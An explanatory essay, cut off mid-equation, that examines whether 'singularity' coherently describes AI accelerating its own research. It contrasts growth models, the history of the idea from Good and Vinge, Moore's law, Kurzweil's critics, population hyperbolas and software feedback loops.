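# Is "technological singularity" a coherent description of AI speeding up its own development?

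## What is claimed and what the words mean

The technological singularity is a supposed point at which technological progress becomes so fast, or so unforeseeable, that ordinary description fails. Writers have proposed several causes, including computer networks that become intelligent and people who merge with their machines. Most discussion now concerns artificial intelligence (AI) that speeds up its own development.

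The argument is that companies will use AI to keep AI progress going, because making a better AI system is intellectual work. Somebody has to think of a new training method, write the code, run the experiment and interpret the results. AI systems are taking over many kinds of intellectual work, and there is no obvious reason this kind would be an exception.

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe the process as a feedback loop. (Their co-authors include staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies in question.) As AI systems get better and faster at AI research and development, they enlarge the workforce that does it. The larger workforce produces better AI systems, which enlarge the workforce again. Other technologies already have feedback loops like this. Better computer chips run better chip-design software,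 which helps engineers design better chips. Chan and colleagues suggest that AI may be different because AI systems can replace people in a growing share of the work, so that each advance in software speeds up a larger part of the process.

So far there is little to quarrel with. The quarrels are about how much follows.

### Four claims

People who talk about AI building AI may be making any of four claims, and they often slide from one to another without noticing.

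The weakest claim is that AI contributes to AI research, which is already true. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University. People from the leading AI companies confirmed there that they use their own best models to help build the next ones. One of them was using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have made alone. But AI can contribute to research without changing its pace. Some observers see these uses of AI as the start of a self-improvement loop, while others compare them to the move from machine code to modern programming languages, or from paper to spreadsheets.

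A stronger claim is that AI keeps the growth rate (the percentage by which something grows each year) constant. This would be a significant effect, because ideas get harder to find. Chan and colleagues point out that in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, the same rate of progress has taken substantially more research labour as the easy discoveries ran out. Such a field has to keep adding researchers just to hold its pace, and eventually it runs short of people to hire. AI systems could supply the missing labour. They might then do nearly all of the research while progress continued at the same rate as before.

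A still stronger claim is that AI raises the growth rate. In this case, the extra research labour more than makes up for new ideas getting harder to find, so progress gets faster in percentage terms. Toner and colleagues found no consensus among experts at their workshop on whether AI progress is more likely to accelerate or to level off, even if companies keep using more AI in their research.

The strongest claim is that the quantity in question grows past every finite level before a definite date. A mathematical model with this property has a *finite-time singularity*.

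An invented example may help distinguish these. Suppose some measure of AI quality has doubled every twelve months, and the next doubling would take fifteen months without help from AI. If AI cuts the fifteen months to fourteen, it has contributed, but progress has still slowed. If AI cuts them to twelve, it has kept the growth rate constant. If it cuts them to nine, it has raised the growth rate. If every later doubling also takes three quarters as long as the one before, the measure diverges, with infinitely many doublings in three years, because 9 + 6.75 + 5.06 + … adds up to 36 months.

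Divergence implies a rising growth rate along the way, and the claim that AI is raising the growth rate implies that AI contributes. Neither implication holds in reverse. A figure for how much of a company's code AI writes is evidence of contribution, but it isn't enough to show which of the example's cases we are in.

Chan and colleagues use a single number, the *returns to research effort*, or *r*, to summarise the balance between research labour and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas once AI does all of the research. If *r* is below 1, progress fades over time. At exactly 1 it continues at the same rate, and above 1 it accelerates for as long as *r* stays above 1. Progress diverges only if *r* stays above 1 however good the systems become, and they say that *r* must eventually drop below 1 because AI progress will run into computational and physical limits.

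### Kinds of growth

The difference between the claims depends on the exact meaning of "exponential", a word that means little more than "very fast" in everyday speech. In the table below, all four quantities start at 100 and reach 125 after one year.

| | Linear | Exponential | Super-exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | add 25 each year | add 25% each year | add 25%, then 30%, then 35%, and so on | 500 ÷ (5 − years elapsed) |
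| Start | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Year 1 | 125 | 125 | 125 | 125 |
| Year 2 | 150 | 156 | 163 | 167 |
| Year 3 | 175 | 195 | 219 | 250 |
| Year 4 | 200 | 244 | 307 | 500 |
| Year 5 | 225 | 305 | 445 | no finite value |
| Year 10 | 350 | 931 | 4,647 | no value |

Linear growth adds the same amount in each period. Exponential growth adds the same percentage in each period, so the *doubling time* (the time a quantity takes to double) stays the same. At 25% a year, a quantity doubles about every 3.1 years, whether it is going from 100 to 200 or from a million to two million. In super-exponential growth, the percentage keeps rising, so the doubling time keeps shrinking.

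Hyperbolic growth is a special case of super-exponential growth, and the only one in the table with a finite-time singularity. The first doubling takes two and a half years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit within five years. The quantity reaches 6,000 one month before the end of year five and about 182,500 one day before. At the end of year five, the formula divides 500 by zero and so gives no value.

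The super-exponential column has no such date. It eventually passes any given number, but its value is always finite, and after ten years it has reached 4,647. Growth can therefore accelerate forever without becoming infinite at any particular time. Exponential growth is even further from a singularity. The computer scientist Toby Walsh shows this in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* by comparing 1/(1 − *t*), which becomes infinite when *t* reaches 1, with 2 to the power *t*, which has a finite value and slope at every moment. He observes that many proponents of a technological singularity argue only for exponential growth.

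The claims fit the columns fairly well. The claim of a constant growth rate matches the exponential column, and the claim of divergence matches the hyperbolic one. The claim that AI raises the growth rate is less specific. It could mean super-exponential growth, where the rate keeps rising, or a single jump, say from 25% to 50% a year, after which growth is exponential again at the higher rate. People who predict "acceleration" do not always say which they expect.

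The kind of growth also depends on the scale used to measure it. Walsh notes that exponential growth in intelligence becomes linear if one measures intelligence by its logarithm. "AI progress is exponential" therefore has no definite meaning until someone specifies the quantity and the units.

### Where the idea comes from

The word "singularity" entered the discussion through the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's obituary of his friend John von Neumann, *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation between them about how technology and the human way of life were changing ever faster. The change seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. Ulam's account of the conversation is a single sentence that does not mention intelligent machines, give a date or explain the acceleration.

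One sentence of recollection is thin evidence for what anyone meant by "singularity", but both men were mathematicians and may have meant it technically. In complex analysis (the calculus of functions of complex numbers), an *essential singularity* is a point near which a function doesn't approach any value, even infinity. Both men would have known the term. If they meant it in this sense, it suggests that description breaks down more than that a quantity shoots upwards.

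The feedback argument came a few years later, from the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human being, however clever. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better ones. Good concludes that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century.

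The early steps of Good's argument hold up well. A machine that is better than people at every intellectual activity is, by definition, better than people at designing machines. But an explosion doesn't follow from a machine's ability to design a better one, because that leaves open how much better the new machine would be and how long it would take to design. In Walsh's simple counterexample, each generation improves by only half as much as the last one did, so the system can go on improving itself for ever without more than doubling its original intelligence. Good's argument needs machine designers to raise the rate of progress, but his premises establish only that they contribute to it.

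Good also assumed a more capable machine than the current argument requires, one that outperforms everyone at every intellectual task. An AI system that is good at AI research and mediocre at other tasks could start the loop, even while people still do much of the work.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the idea its popular form at a NASA symposium. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He added that he would be surprised if such intelligence appeared before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it could come from AI, large computer networks, close links between people and computers, or biological improvements to the human brain. Vinge noted that von Neumann seemed to have been thinking of ordinary technological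 progress, but he thought a singularity required intelligence greater than human.

Vinge combines several ideas. Minds greater than ours would drive progress much more rapidly, which is acceleration. They would also create still more intelligent minds on a still shorter time scale. If the time scales shrank quickly enough, as in the example of the doublings, the result would be divergence, though Vinge never goes that far. He calls the change an "exponential runaway", but an exponential never reaches infinity in a finite time. He chose the word singularity because the change is "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", a reason unrelated to rates of growth. For what would happen a month or two afterwards, he offers only analogies, the best of which is the rise of humankind among the animals.

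### Three senses of "singularity"

Vinge's essay influenced later uses of the term. Anders Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* lists nine meanings found in the literature. Some overlap, and some hardly resemble each other. In one, the singularity is the moment when growth stops speeding up and begins to slow down. Three senses are relevant to AI speeding up its own development.

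In the mathematical sense, a singularity occurs where a quantity diverges. This sense requires the strongest of the four claims, which almost nobody defends as a claim about the real world. Sandberg lists it as "infinite progress" and says that few people, if any, find it plausible. The only possible exception he could think of was Frank Tipler's theory that the universe will hold infinite information at the final moment of its collapse. Sandberg also regrets that the word "singularity" has led people to assume that its users mean a mathematical singularity, and so to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical.

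Many philosophers and AI researchers use "singularity" to mean acceleration through feedback, which is Good's idea under a newer name. In *The Singularity*, David Chalmers describes an explosion to ever greater levels of intelligence as each generation of machines creates more intelligent machines. In a later reply to his critics, he treats "singularity" and "intelligence explosion" as synonyms. David Thorstad, another philosopher, distinguishes them, using "singularity" for the break in human history that results from the explosion. For there to be acceleration, AI must raise the growth rate. A feedback loop alone isn't enough, because its gains may only offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas, leaving the pace unchanged. Walsh defines the singularity as the point at which a machine can redesign itself and its intelligence starts to grow exponentially, soon exceeding ours by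 orders of magnitude. This definition is careless because, read literally, it would include growth at a constant rate, provided the rate was high enough.

The remaining sense is a limit to prediction, which Vinge gave as his reason for using the word. It depends on little in the four claims. On this view, we can't predict the future because minds greater than ours will be making the decisions, and such minds could arrive without any acceleration. Sandberg describes a toy model in which human intelligence stays fixed while machine intelligence starts very low, rises in a straight line and eventually passes ours. This requires only that progress continue for long enough, and AI labour helps with that if ideas are getting harder to find. A rising growth rate would give us less warning.

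The mathematical and predictive senses can conflict. A hyperbolic formula forecasts a definite value for the quantity on every day up to the singularity, and a definite date for the singularity itself.

### What an intelligence explosion is

Because "singularity" has so many meanings, researchers who study the feedback loop have increasingly returned to Good's term, *intelligence explosion*, and defined it more narrowly. Chan and colleagues define it as a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI, that compresses advances that would otherwise take years into months or less. Toner and colleagues describe much the same thing as "compounding acceleration", in which improvements that AI makes to AI build on themselves.

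This is the claim that AI raises the growth rate, with a rough threshold for how much. Nobody would call a 10% increase in the pace of progress an explosion, but a tenfold increase would qualify. A year's worth of progress at the old pace would then take about five weeks. Applying the definition means comparing progress with what would have happened otherwise, which nobody can observe, and it assumes that the amount of progress in a year can be quantified. Chan and colleagues concede that the term is tricky to define precisely and leave that for future work.

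The definition allows an intelligence explosion to be finite and temporary. If the pace of AI progress rose tenfold, stayed there for a year and then collapsed as the research ran into physical limits, that would still count as one. Chan and colleagues use growth equations that, followed far enough, yield infinite progress in finite time, but they treat this as the point where the equations break down, because some problems have to be solved in sequence and hardware speed is limited. Showing that no real quantity becomes infinite therefore doesn't refute anything they claim. Whether three years of AI research could happen in four months is a separate and much harder question.

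## Trends that are called laws

Many expectations about AI rest on past trends. Someone plots a quantity over several decades, such as the number of transistors on a computer chip, and finds that it has grown by about the same percentage every year. After a while people call the pattern a law and use it to predict future values. The two best-known cases are Moore's law, which is about chips, and Ray Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, which is about technology in general. If either were a law like the laws of physics, people could use it to predict rapid progress without a theory of AI research.

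The philosopher Karl Popper distinguished laws from trends in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), a book against the idea that history follows laws of development. A law, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains, is universal in form. A trend is a statement about one particular stretch of history, and it may reverse when the conditions behind it change. One of Popper's examples of a law, quoted in Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism*, is that every thread of a given structure breaks above a certain weight. If a particular thread can carry one pound and somebody hangs two pounds on it, it follows from the law that the thread will break. By contrast, "Chip density doubled every two years from 1975 to 1995" describes one industry over twenty years and implies nothing about 1996.

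Popper accepted that trends exist. He thought that people could sometimes explain them, and that an explained trend would last as long as the conditions that explained it. In his view, the mistake was to treat a trend as unconditional, which people do because they cannot imagine the circumstances in which it would end. For instance, Marx's "accumulation of means of production" would hardly continue in a rapidly shrinking population.

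No technological trend is a law by this standard, but a prediction can be reliable without being a law. Astronomers can predict eclipses far ahead, although "there will be an eclipse on this date" is no more universal than a sentence about chips. They can do this because they know the laws of motion and because the solar system is isolated and repetitive enough for conditions to stay stable. For a technological trend, too, it is more useful to ask what has kept it going and whether that will last than to ask whether it is a law.

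### Moore's law

Gordon Moore was directing research and development at Fairchild Semiconductor, a chip manufacturer, when he made the forecast now called Moore's law. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) considered how many components a manufacturer should put on a chip to minimize the cost of each component. Adding components spreads the cost of the silicon and its package more widely, but it also increases the share of chips ruined by defects. The number that minimized the cost per component was then about 50 and had been doubling roughly every year. Moore expected it to keep doubling at that rate for at least ten years, which would take it to 65,000 in 1975.

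That forecast turned out well, and ten years later Moore took the trend apart. Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, split the growth since 1959, about 65,000-fold, into three factors. The largest chips had grown about 20 times in area. Finer lines had packed about 32 times as many components into the same space. Together these explain a factor of 640, which leaves about 100 for what he called "circuit and device cleverness", much of which consisted in wasting less of the surface. Moore saw no reason for the first two factors to slow down. But there was little waste left to eliminate, so he allowed cleverness one more factor of four at most, and predicted that by the end of the decade a doubling would take about two years instead of one. (A rough check: the sixteen years contained sixteen doublings, of which area and finer lines supplied a little over nine. Nine and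 a bit doublings in sixteen years is one every 21 months or so.)

Moore did something very close to what Popper recommends. He explained the trend, found a condition that was about to fail, and changed the forecast before the data changed. The original Moore's law therefore lasted only about sixteen years, and people then used the name for a slower trend.

*Establishing Moore's Law* (Mollick, 2006) describes what people call Moore's law as several laws that replaced one another, each credited with the good record of the one before. Some of the trend's smoothness also came from the choice of chips. Moore's 1975 graph has no points between 1965 and 1968 because, as he later explained, it was hard to find a product from those years that came close to the potential limit. That was reasonable for a graph of the best that factories could do. But in 1977 Robert Noyce, who founded Intel with Moore,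 reprinted it in two widely read articles without the qualification, and it began to look like a record of chips in general. Even the 1975 forecast was partly lucky. Moore expected a new type of memory chip to use up the remaining gains from clever design over several years. The chip proved too sensitive to natural background radiation, and the slowdown came almost at once, so his forecast had the right slope but too high a level.

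From the late 1970s the trend became much steadier. Mollick's figures for memory chips, which run to the mid-1990s, give a doubling about every 26 months. One reason is that the industry treated Moore's law as a target. A chip manufacturer needs new materials and machines from other firms for each generation of chips, and those firms need to know years in advance what to build, so the law gave them all a schedule. *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (Lécuyer, 2020) describes how Moore and his closest associates promoted the law because Intel could not keep to it alone, and how they set up national and later international "roadmaps" to fix the direction and pace of innovation. Companies spent what they needed to keep pace because they expected their competitors to do the same. Moore was embarrassed by the term "Moore's law" for years, but relaxed once it had become, in his words, "something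 that almost drove the semiconductor industry" (quoted in Bits&Chips, *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*).

A schedule can lead firms to spend money on research, but it can't make the research easy. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) treat growth as the effective number of researchers multiplied by the growth each produces. They calculate the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers, so it includes equipment as well as people. They find that doubling chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers today as in the early 1970s. *Summary*, Harris's (2024) digest of Thorstad's paper against the singularity hypothesis, gives the period as 1971 to 2014. Research productivity falls by about 6.8% a year, according to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), which reported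 on an earlier version of the Bloom paper.

At that rate productivity halves about every ten years, so the industry had to double its research effort every ten years to keep the same pace. Density doubled 21 or 22 times in those 43 years, and each doubling took about 14% more research effort than the last. So the famous straight line depended on exponential growth in research effort, which the graph didn't show.

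These figures depend on counting progress in percentages. A doubling in the early 1970s added a few thousand transistors to a chip, and a doubling in 2014 added billions, so the number of transistors added per researcher rose enormously. Percentages are still the right measure, because Moore's law is a claim about percentage growth.

The finding undermines one popular inference from Moore's law to an intelligence explosion. In Harris's account, the philosopher Nick Bostrom claimed that a roughly constant design effort had doubled the capacity of computers every 18 months. If so, any improvement in the designers should make the doublings come faster. But the effort was growing all along, so some of the improvement would be needed just to maintain the pace. In terms of the four claims, Moore's law is a case of a constant growth rate that took increasing effort to sustain.

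### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil, an inventor and author, proposed a much more general law in 1999 and set it out in his essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). It holds that the pace of change in evolutionary systems, including biological evolution and technology, tends to increase exponentially, because each advance provides better tools for making the next. He writes that the twenty-first century "will be more like 20,000 years of progress" at the rate of 2001. He gets this figure by assuming that the pace doubles every ten years. Counting each decade at the pace it reaches by its end gives 10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years of progress.

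The essay includes a small mathematical model. Let *W* be our knowledge of how to build computers, and *V* the computing power that a given sum of money buys. Kurzweil assumes that *V* is proportional to *W*, and that we gain new knowledge at a rate proportional to *V*:

*V* = *aW* and d*W*/d*t* = *bV*, so d*W*/d*t* = *abW*

A quantity that grows in proportion to itself grows exponentially, here at the constant rate *ab*. Kurzweil then assumes that spending on computers also grows exponentially. This multiplies the growth rate by a rising factor, so growth becomes super-exponential. There is still no finite-time singularity, and Kurzweil does not expect literal infinity.

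The assumption to watch is the one about new knowledge. Doubling the computing power doubles the amount of new knowledge per year, which is the same percentage of a stock of knowledge that has doubled too. In other words, the model assumes that better computers exactly make up for the growing difficulty of raising *W* by another 1%. It might be so, but there is no argument for it in the equations. And the chip industry's record does not fit what comes next. In Kurzweil's model growing expenditure makes the growth rate rise. In the figures that Bloom and colleagues collected, an 18-fold increase in research effort only held it steady. (Spending on computers and spending on chip research are different things, so this is a mismatch more than a refutation.)

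Kurzweil's best evidence is a graph of how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy, beginning around 1900. It covers five technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors, and integrated circuits, which are the subject of Moore's law. Each technology follows an S-shaped curve, improving slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears its limits. As one levels off, another takes over, so the overall trend keeps rising. This trend can't be explained entirely as a self-fulfilling prophecy, because most of the early points predate Moore's forecast, and nobody in 1930 was building calculators to meet a roadmap.

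Kurzweil argues that a successor arrives on time because, when a technology stalls, the pressure to replace it grows and draws research toward finding a replacement. This has happened in computing more than once since he wrote. When single processors stopped getting much faster in the 2000s, the industry turned to chips that do many calculations at once, and the seven latest points on an updated version of his graph are all Nvidia graphics processors. But pressure doesn't always produce a successor, and counting only the technologies that took over leaves out the cases where none did. Airliners fly no faster than they did in the 1960s, and Concorde, which might have started the next curve, retired in 2003 without a replacement.

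Popper's more general objection to this kind of forecast was that no science can predict the course of a history that depends on discoveries, because nobody can know today what people will only discover tomorrow. Kurzweil has a decent reply. The path of a single gas molecule is unpredictable, yet the pressure of the gas obeys simple laws, and technology might likewise be predictable in the aggregate even if no particular invention is. That may be so, but physicists have tested the gas laws on many gases in many containers, and there is only one history of technology to test Kurzweil's law on.

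### Three critics

Kurzweil's other main evidence is a chart of milestones, from the origin of life to the personal computer. It plots how long ago each event happened against the time until the next one, both on logarithmic scales. The points lie near a straight line, and the gaps between events shrink towards the present. Theodore Modis, a physicist turned forecaster who had compiled milestones himself, objected that such data depend heavily on what the compiler counts as a milestone. He also argued that an S-curve, with the fastest change about now, fits the data at least as well.

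The choice of events could produce the line. If someone lists one memorable event from 10 years ago, one from 100 years ago, and so on up to 100,000 years ago, the gaps are 90, 900, 9,000 and 90,000 years. These make a straight line on Kurzweil's axes, converging on the present. Someone who followed the same rule in 1900 would have found history converging on 1900. The effect only requires people to remember the recent past in more detail than the remote past.

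To answer the charge that he had picked events to suit his theory, Kurzweil plotted fifteen lists from different sources, including the Encyclopaedia Britannica and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and found much the same pattern in all of them. This is a good answer to that charge, but it doesn't solve the problem of memory, since the people who made the lists were all looking back from about the same date. Few people would deny that more has changed since 1750 than in the thousand years before, but the chart adds a smooth curve with a date at the end of it, and both depend on which events are listed.

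In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann denies that technology as a whole has been speeding up. He compares his own life with his grandmother's. Between the 1880s and the 1960s, she saw the arrival of electric light, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics, nuclear power and the computer, and child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80%. Nordmann, born in 1956, has seen the information age, reproductive medicine, and a moon landing that led to little. He accepts that computing power has doubled every 18 to 24 months, but objects that Kurzweil's followers extend that curve to medicine, nanotechnology and the brain, where nothing comparable has happened.

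This is no better as evidence than Kurzweil's chart, because Nordmann also chose his own milestones. One reader commented that he had shared Nordmann's impression until he tried listing the changes since about 1957. The child mortality figure is better evidence because it is a measurement, but a rate that has already fallen by 80% has little room to fall by as much again.

Kurzweil would reply that the law applies to information technologies, and that other fields join the curve as they become information technologies. Genetics is his best case. Sequencing a human genome cost about 10 million dollars in 2007 and about a thousand a decade later, a far faster fall than Moore's law would give. Later progress in brain–machine interfaces, Nordmann's example, also gives Kurzweil some support. Nordmann mocked the expectation that these interfaces would go from 40 bits a minute in 2006 to the speed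 of speech by 2020. They didn't, but in 2023 two research groups in California decoded the attempted speech of paralysed patients at 62 and 78 words a minute, roughly half the speed of conversation.

The reply still weakens Kurzweil's position. If a field counts as an information technology only once it improves exponentially, the law can't fail. If there is some independent test, the law covers only computing, sequencing and a few related fields, which is much less than "technology". Nordmann also notes that a "lab on a chip" can take many more measurements from a drop of blood, but doctors already have more measurements than they can use. Cheap sequencing doesn't answer this objection, because one input to medicine can improve exponentially while medicine progresses slowly.

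In *The Singularity is not coming* (2012), the AI researcher François Chollet turned this into a general theory. He grants that the resources of science have grown exponentially, but says that its results have grown roughly linearly. Physics did not advance 50 times as far between 1940 and 1990 as in the previous fifty years, and may have advanced slightly less. He argues that the first people in a field make the discoveries that offer a lot for little effort, so growing resources only compensate for growing difficulty.

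He illustrates this with a simulation. A field contains, say, 100 possible discoveries, each with a random impact and requiring a random amount of effort. Researchers arrive one after another, each capable of the same total effort, and make the most valuable set of remaining discoveries they can within that limit. On average the first achieves 801 points of impact, the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet calls this an exponential decline, but an exponential decline has a constant ratio, which would have put the third researcher at about 120.

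Chollet then imagines an AI that researches AI and builds each finding into itself. Each discovery speeds up the next but is smaller than the last by a constant factor. The combined size of the discoveries therefore approaches a ceiling, and so does the speed-up. Because the discoveries keep shrinking, progress slows toward zero, though with exponentially growing hardware it could continue at a linear rate. Like Walsh's counterexample to Good, this shows that self-improvement need not lead to an explosion. But the example is no evidence that real discoveries shrink by a constant factor, and Chollet says he has no data. He also concedes that progress could look exponential at first if there are enough big discoveries to make. If that early growth were dramatic enough, it would count as an intelligence explosion as Chan and colleagues define it.

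Bloom and colleagues have since supplied data that Chollet lacked, and it supports half of his theory. Research effort did rise to offset growing difficulty, but in their case studies this sustained exponential growth, whereas Chollet expected linear growth. The remaining disagreement is largely about units. Kurzweil would point to calculations per dollar, and Chollet would reply that calculations are a resource and understanding is the result. Harris cites a study by Thompson and colleagues that seems to favour Chollet, in which exponential improvements in hardware brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding. But whether those gains count as linear depends on how one scores a chess player or a forecast. Chollet also remarked that AI itself had followed slow, linear growth since the 1950s, but he published this in August 2012, a few weeks before a neural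 network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin and set off the present boom.

### Friday, 13 November 2026

The most instructive trend of all was about people. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published a paper in *Science* entitled "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". They had fitted a curve to estimates of world population over two thousand years, and the best fit was very nearly a hyperbola:

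*N* = 179 billion ÷ (2026.87 − year)^0.99

The formula divides by zero at 2026.87, or 13 November 2026. That date is also the 115th anniversary of von Foerster's birth, and he and his coauthors wrote the paper partly in fun. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (October 2026), Li, Gao and colleagues remark that the date is a month away and the world's population is still finite. The table compares the formula with modern population estimates, the earliest of which are little more than educated guesses.

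| Year | Formula (billions) | Estimate (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 to 0.3 |
| 1500 | 0.36 | about 0.45 |
| 1800 | 0.83 | about 0.95 |
| 1900 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 |
| 7 October 2026 | 1,700 | 8.3 |

The fit is impressive for a curve with three adjustable numbers. An exponential could not have matched the older data, because the growth rate had been rising for centuries, from a small fraction of 1% a year to about 2%. The doomsday curve's record in the forty years after publication is even more impressive, with world population staying slightly above it until the mid-1990s.

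The economist Michael Kremer explained why in *Population Growth and Technological Change: One Million B.C. to 1990* (1993). For most of history, he assumed, people lived near subsistence. When somebody improved farming or tools, the land could feed more people, and the population grew until incomes were back where they had started. Population therefore kept step with technology. Kremer also assumed that each person has the same chance of thinking of something useful, and that everyone can then copy it. Twice as many people have twice as many ideas, so technology improves at twice the percentage rate. Putting the two together in their simplest form, the growth rate of the population *P* is proportional to *P* itself:

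(d*P*/d*t*) ÷ *P* = *kP*, which gives *P* = 1 ÷ (*k*(*T* − *t*))

That is a hyperbola with a singularity at the date *T*.

Because Kremer proposed a cause, he could look for other consequences of it. If more people means more ideas, then regions that lost contact with one another should have developed at different speeds. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age created roughly those conditions by cutting off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and little Flinders Island from the Old World and from each other. By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania in order of size, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. These are only five cases, and they differ in many ways besides population, such as which animals people could domesticate. Still, the theory could have failed this test, which nothing in von Foerster's curve suggested.

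The condition failed when people grew richer and began to have fewer children, from about five per woman in the early 1960s to a little over two now. Better technology still made it possible to feed more people, but the population no longer grew to match. In Kremer's full model, too, population growth falls once incomes are high enough. The growth rate peaked in the 1960s and is now below 1% a year. By 1990 the formula required growth of 2.7% a year and the real rate was under 2%, yet the total population was still close to the curve. Anyone checking only the total would have thought the trend was holding for some twenty years after the process behind it had begun to fail.

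There is some dispute about whether long-run growth was hyperbolic. In the discussion below Harris's summary, Thorstad says that humanity moved from slower to faster modes of growth, but that growth did not accelerate within any of them. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replies that a series of steps upwards over a long period sounds very much like acceleration. The early data are too poor to show whether growth accelerated continuously or in steps, but the singularity in the formula was never going to happen in either case.

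### What AI labour adds

Li and colleagues observe that hyperbolic growth has returned as a hypothesis about software. Kremer's loop ran from people to ideas and from ideas to more people, and it broke because prosperous people chose to have smaller families. Growth in the number of AI workers doesn't depend on that choice. If better AI makes AI labour cheaper, a company can run more of it, up to the limits of its hardware and budget. In the same discussion, Jaime Sevilla, another AI researcher, argues that standard growth models imply hyperbolic growth even with strongly diminishing returns to innovation, provided that AI can do most economically useful work and that the proceeds can buy more AI workers. Thorstad answers that this is a claim about the economy and doesn't show that machines will rapidly become far more intelligent than people.

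The same link bears on Moore's law, since AI labour could go on doubling the chip industry's research effort every ten years after the supply of people ran short. (The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff had modelled machines taking over the work behind Moore's law as early as 1985.)

An argument from AI labour proposes a cause for a trend to continue or steepen, so it doesn't need a law of accelerating returns. Popper recommended imagining how a trend would end. This one would end if research still had to wait for people to do the parts that AI systems couldn't, if companies ran out of hardware for experiments, or if each improvement in AI added less research than the next improvement required. For chips, each doubling historically required about 14% more research effort than the last. The argument can also be tested. Progress should hold up when a company stops hiring researchers but keeps adding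 AI labour, and slow down when it removes the AI labour. A past trend alone doesn't support these predictions, because it is compatible with any cause, including one that has just stopped operating.

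## How AI research labour feeds back into AI progress

In an AI company, the feedback loop runs through software, whereas Kremer's ran through farming. Researchers, human or artificial, think of a change to how the company builds its models, write the code, and test the change on the company's computers. If the change works, it goes into the next model. The result is better *software*, which in this literature means nearly everything about an AI system except the chips: the structure of the neural network, the training method, the choice of data, and the tools and instructions used with the finished model.

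Economists write *A* for *software efficiency*, the amount of AI work that a given amount of hardware yields. If a software change halves the computation that a model needs for a task, *A* doubles, and a company can run twice as many copies of the model on the chips it already owns. When those copies are doing AI research, the change doubles the research labour available to find the next improvement.

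The AI research workforce could be very large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has the hardware to generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. On one set of AI research tasks, models produced an average of about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a working day. Dividing the two gives a workforce of 20 million, which Chan and colleagues say could be ten times too high or too low. The leading companies, by comparison, employ thousands of researchers. But the estimate assumes that an AI system as good as an expert would need no more computing power than today's systems. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers a system that has to run for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies of it would do the work of a few thousand people, at least until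 better software reduced the computing power it needed.

AI systems also help engineers design chips, which creates another feedback loop. This loop is slower because manufacturing chips and building data centres takes years, whereas a company can use an improved model in its own research almost immediately. Much of the research therefore holds hardware fixed and examines whether software alone could drive an explosion. This understates the feedback in one respect, since companies will presumably keep buying hardware. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) combine several technological and economic feedback loops. In their simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of other sectors produces a singularity, in the mathematical sense, within six years. They call the simulation simple, and the accuracy of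 its timing depends on the trends they fitted it to.

### Papers per doubling

Forethought, a research organisation, illustrates the software loop with a hypothetical example that starts with one AI researcher. Each researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double software efficiency. After two months, the same hardware therefore runs two researchers.

Suppose the next doubling takes six papers because the easy ideas are gone. Two researchers need three months to write them. If the doubling after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress slows because the work triples each time while the staff only doubles.

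If each doubling requires only 1.5 times as many papers as the last (2, then 3, then 4.5), the doublings take 2, 1.5, 1.125 months and so on, and infinitely many fit into eight months.

Whether there is an intelligence explosion depends on whether the number of papers needed per doubling grows by more or less than a factor of two each time. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, so diminishing returns to AI research are no objection to an explosion, just as AI enlarging the workforce is no argument for one. If the number of papers exactly doubles each time, every doubling takes two months and growth is exponential.

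### The equation

The economist Charles Jones published the equation behind these examples in 1995, as a description of productivity in a whole economy. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, mention computing hardware, agriculture and medicine as fields to which researchers have since applied it. For AI research it is

d*A*/d*t* = δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(1 − β)

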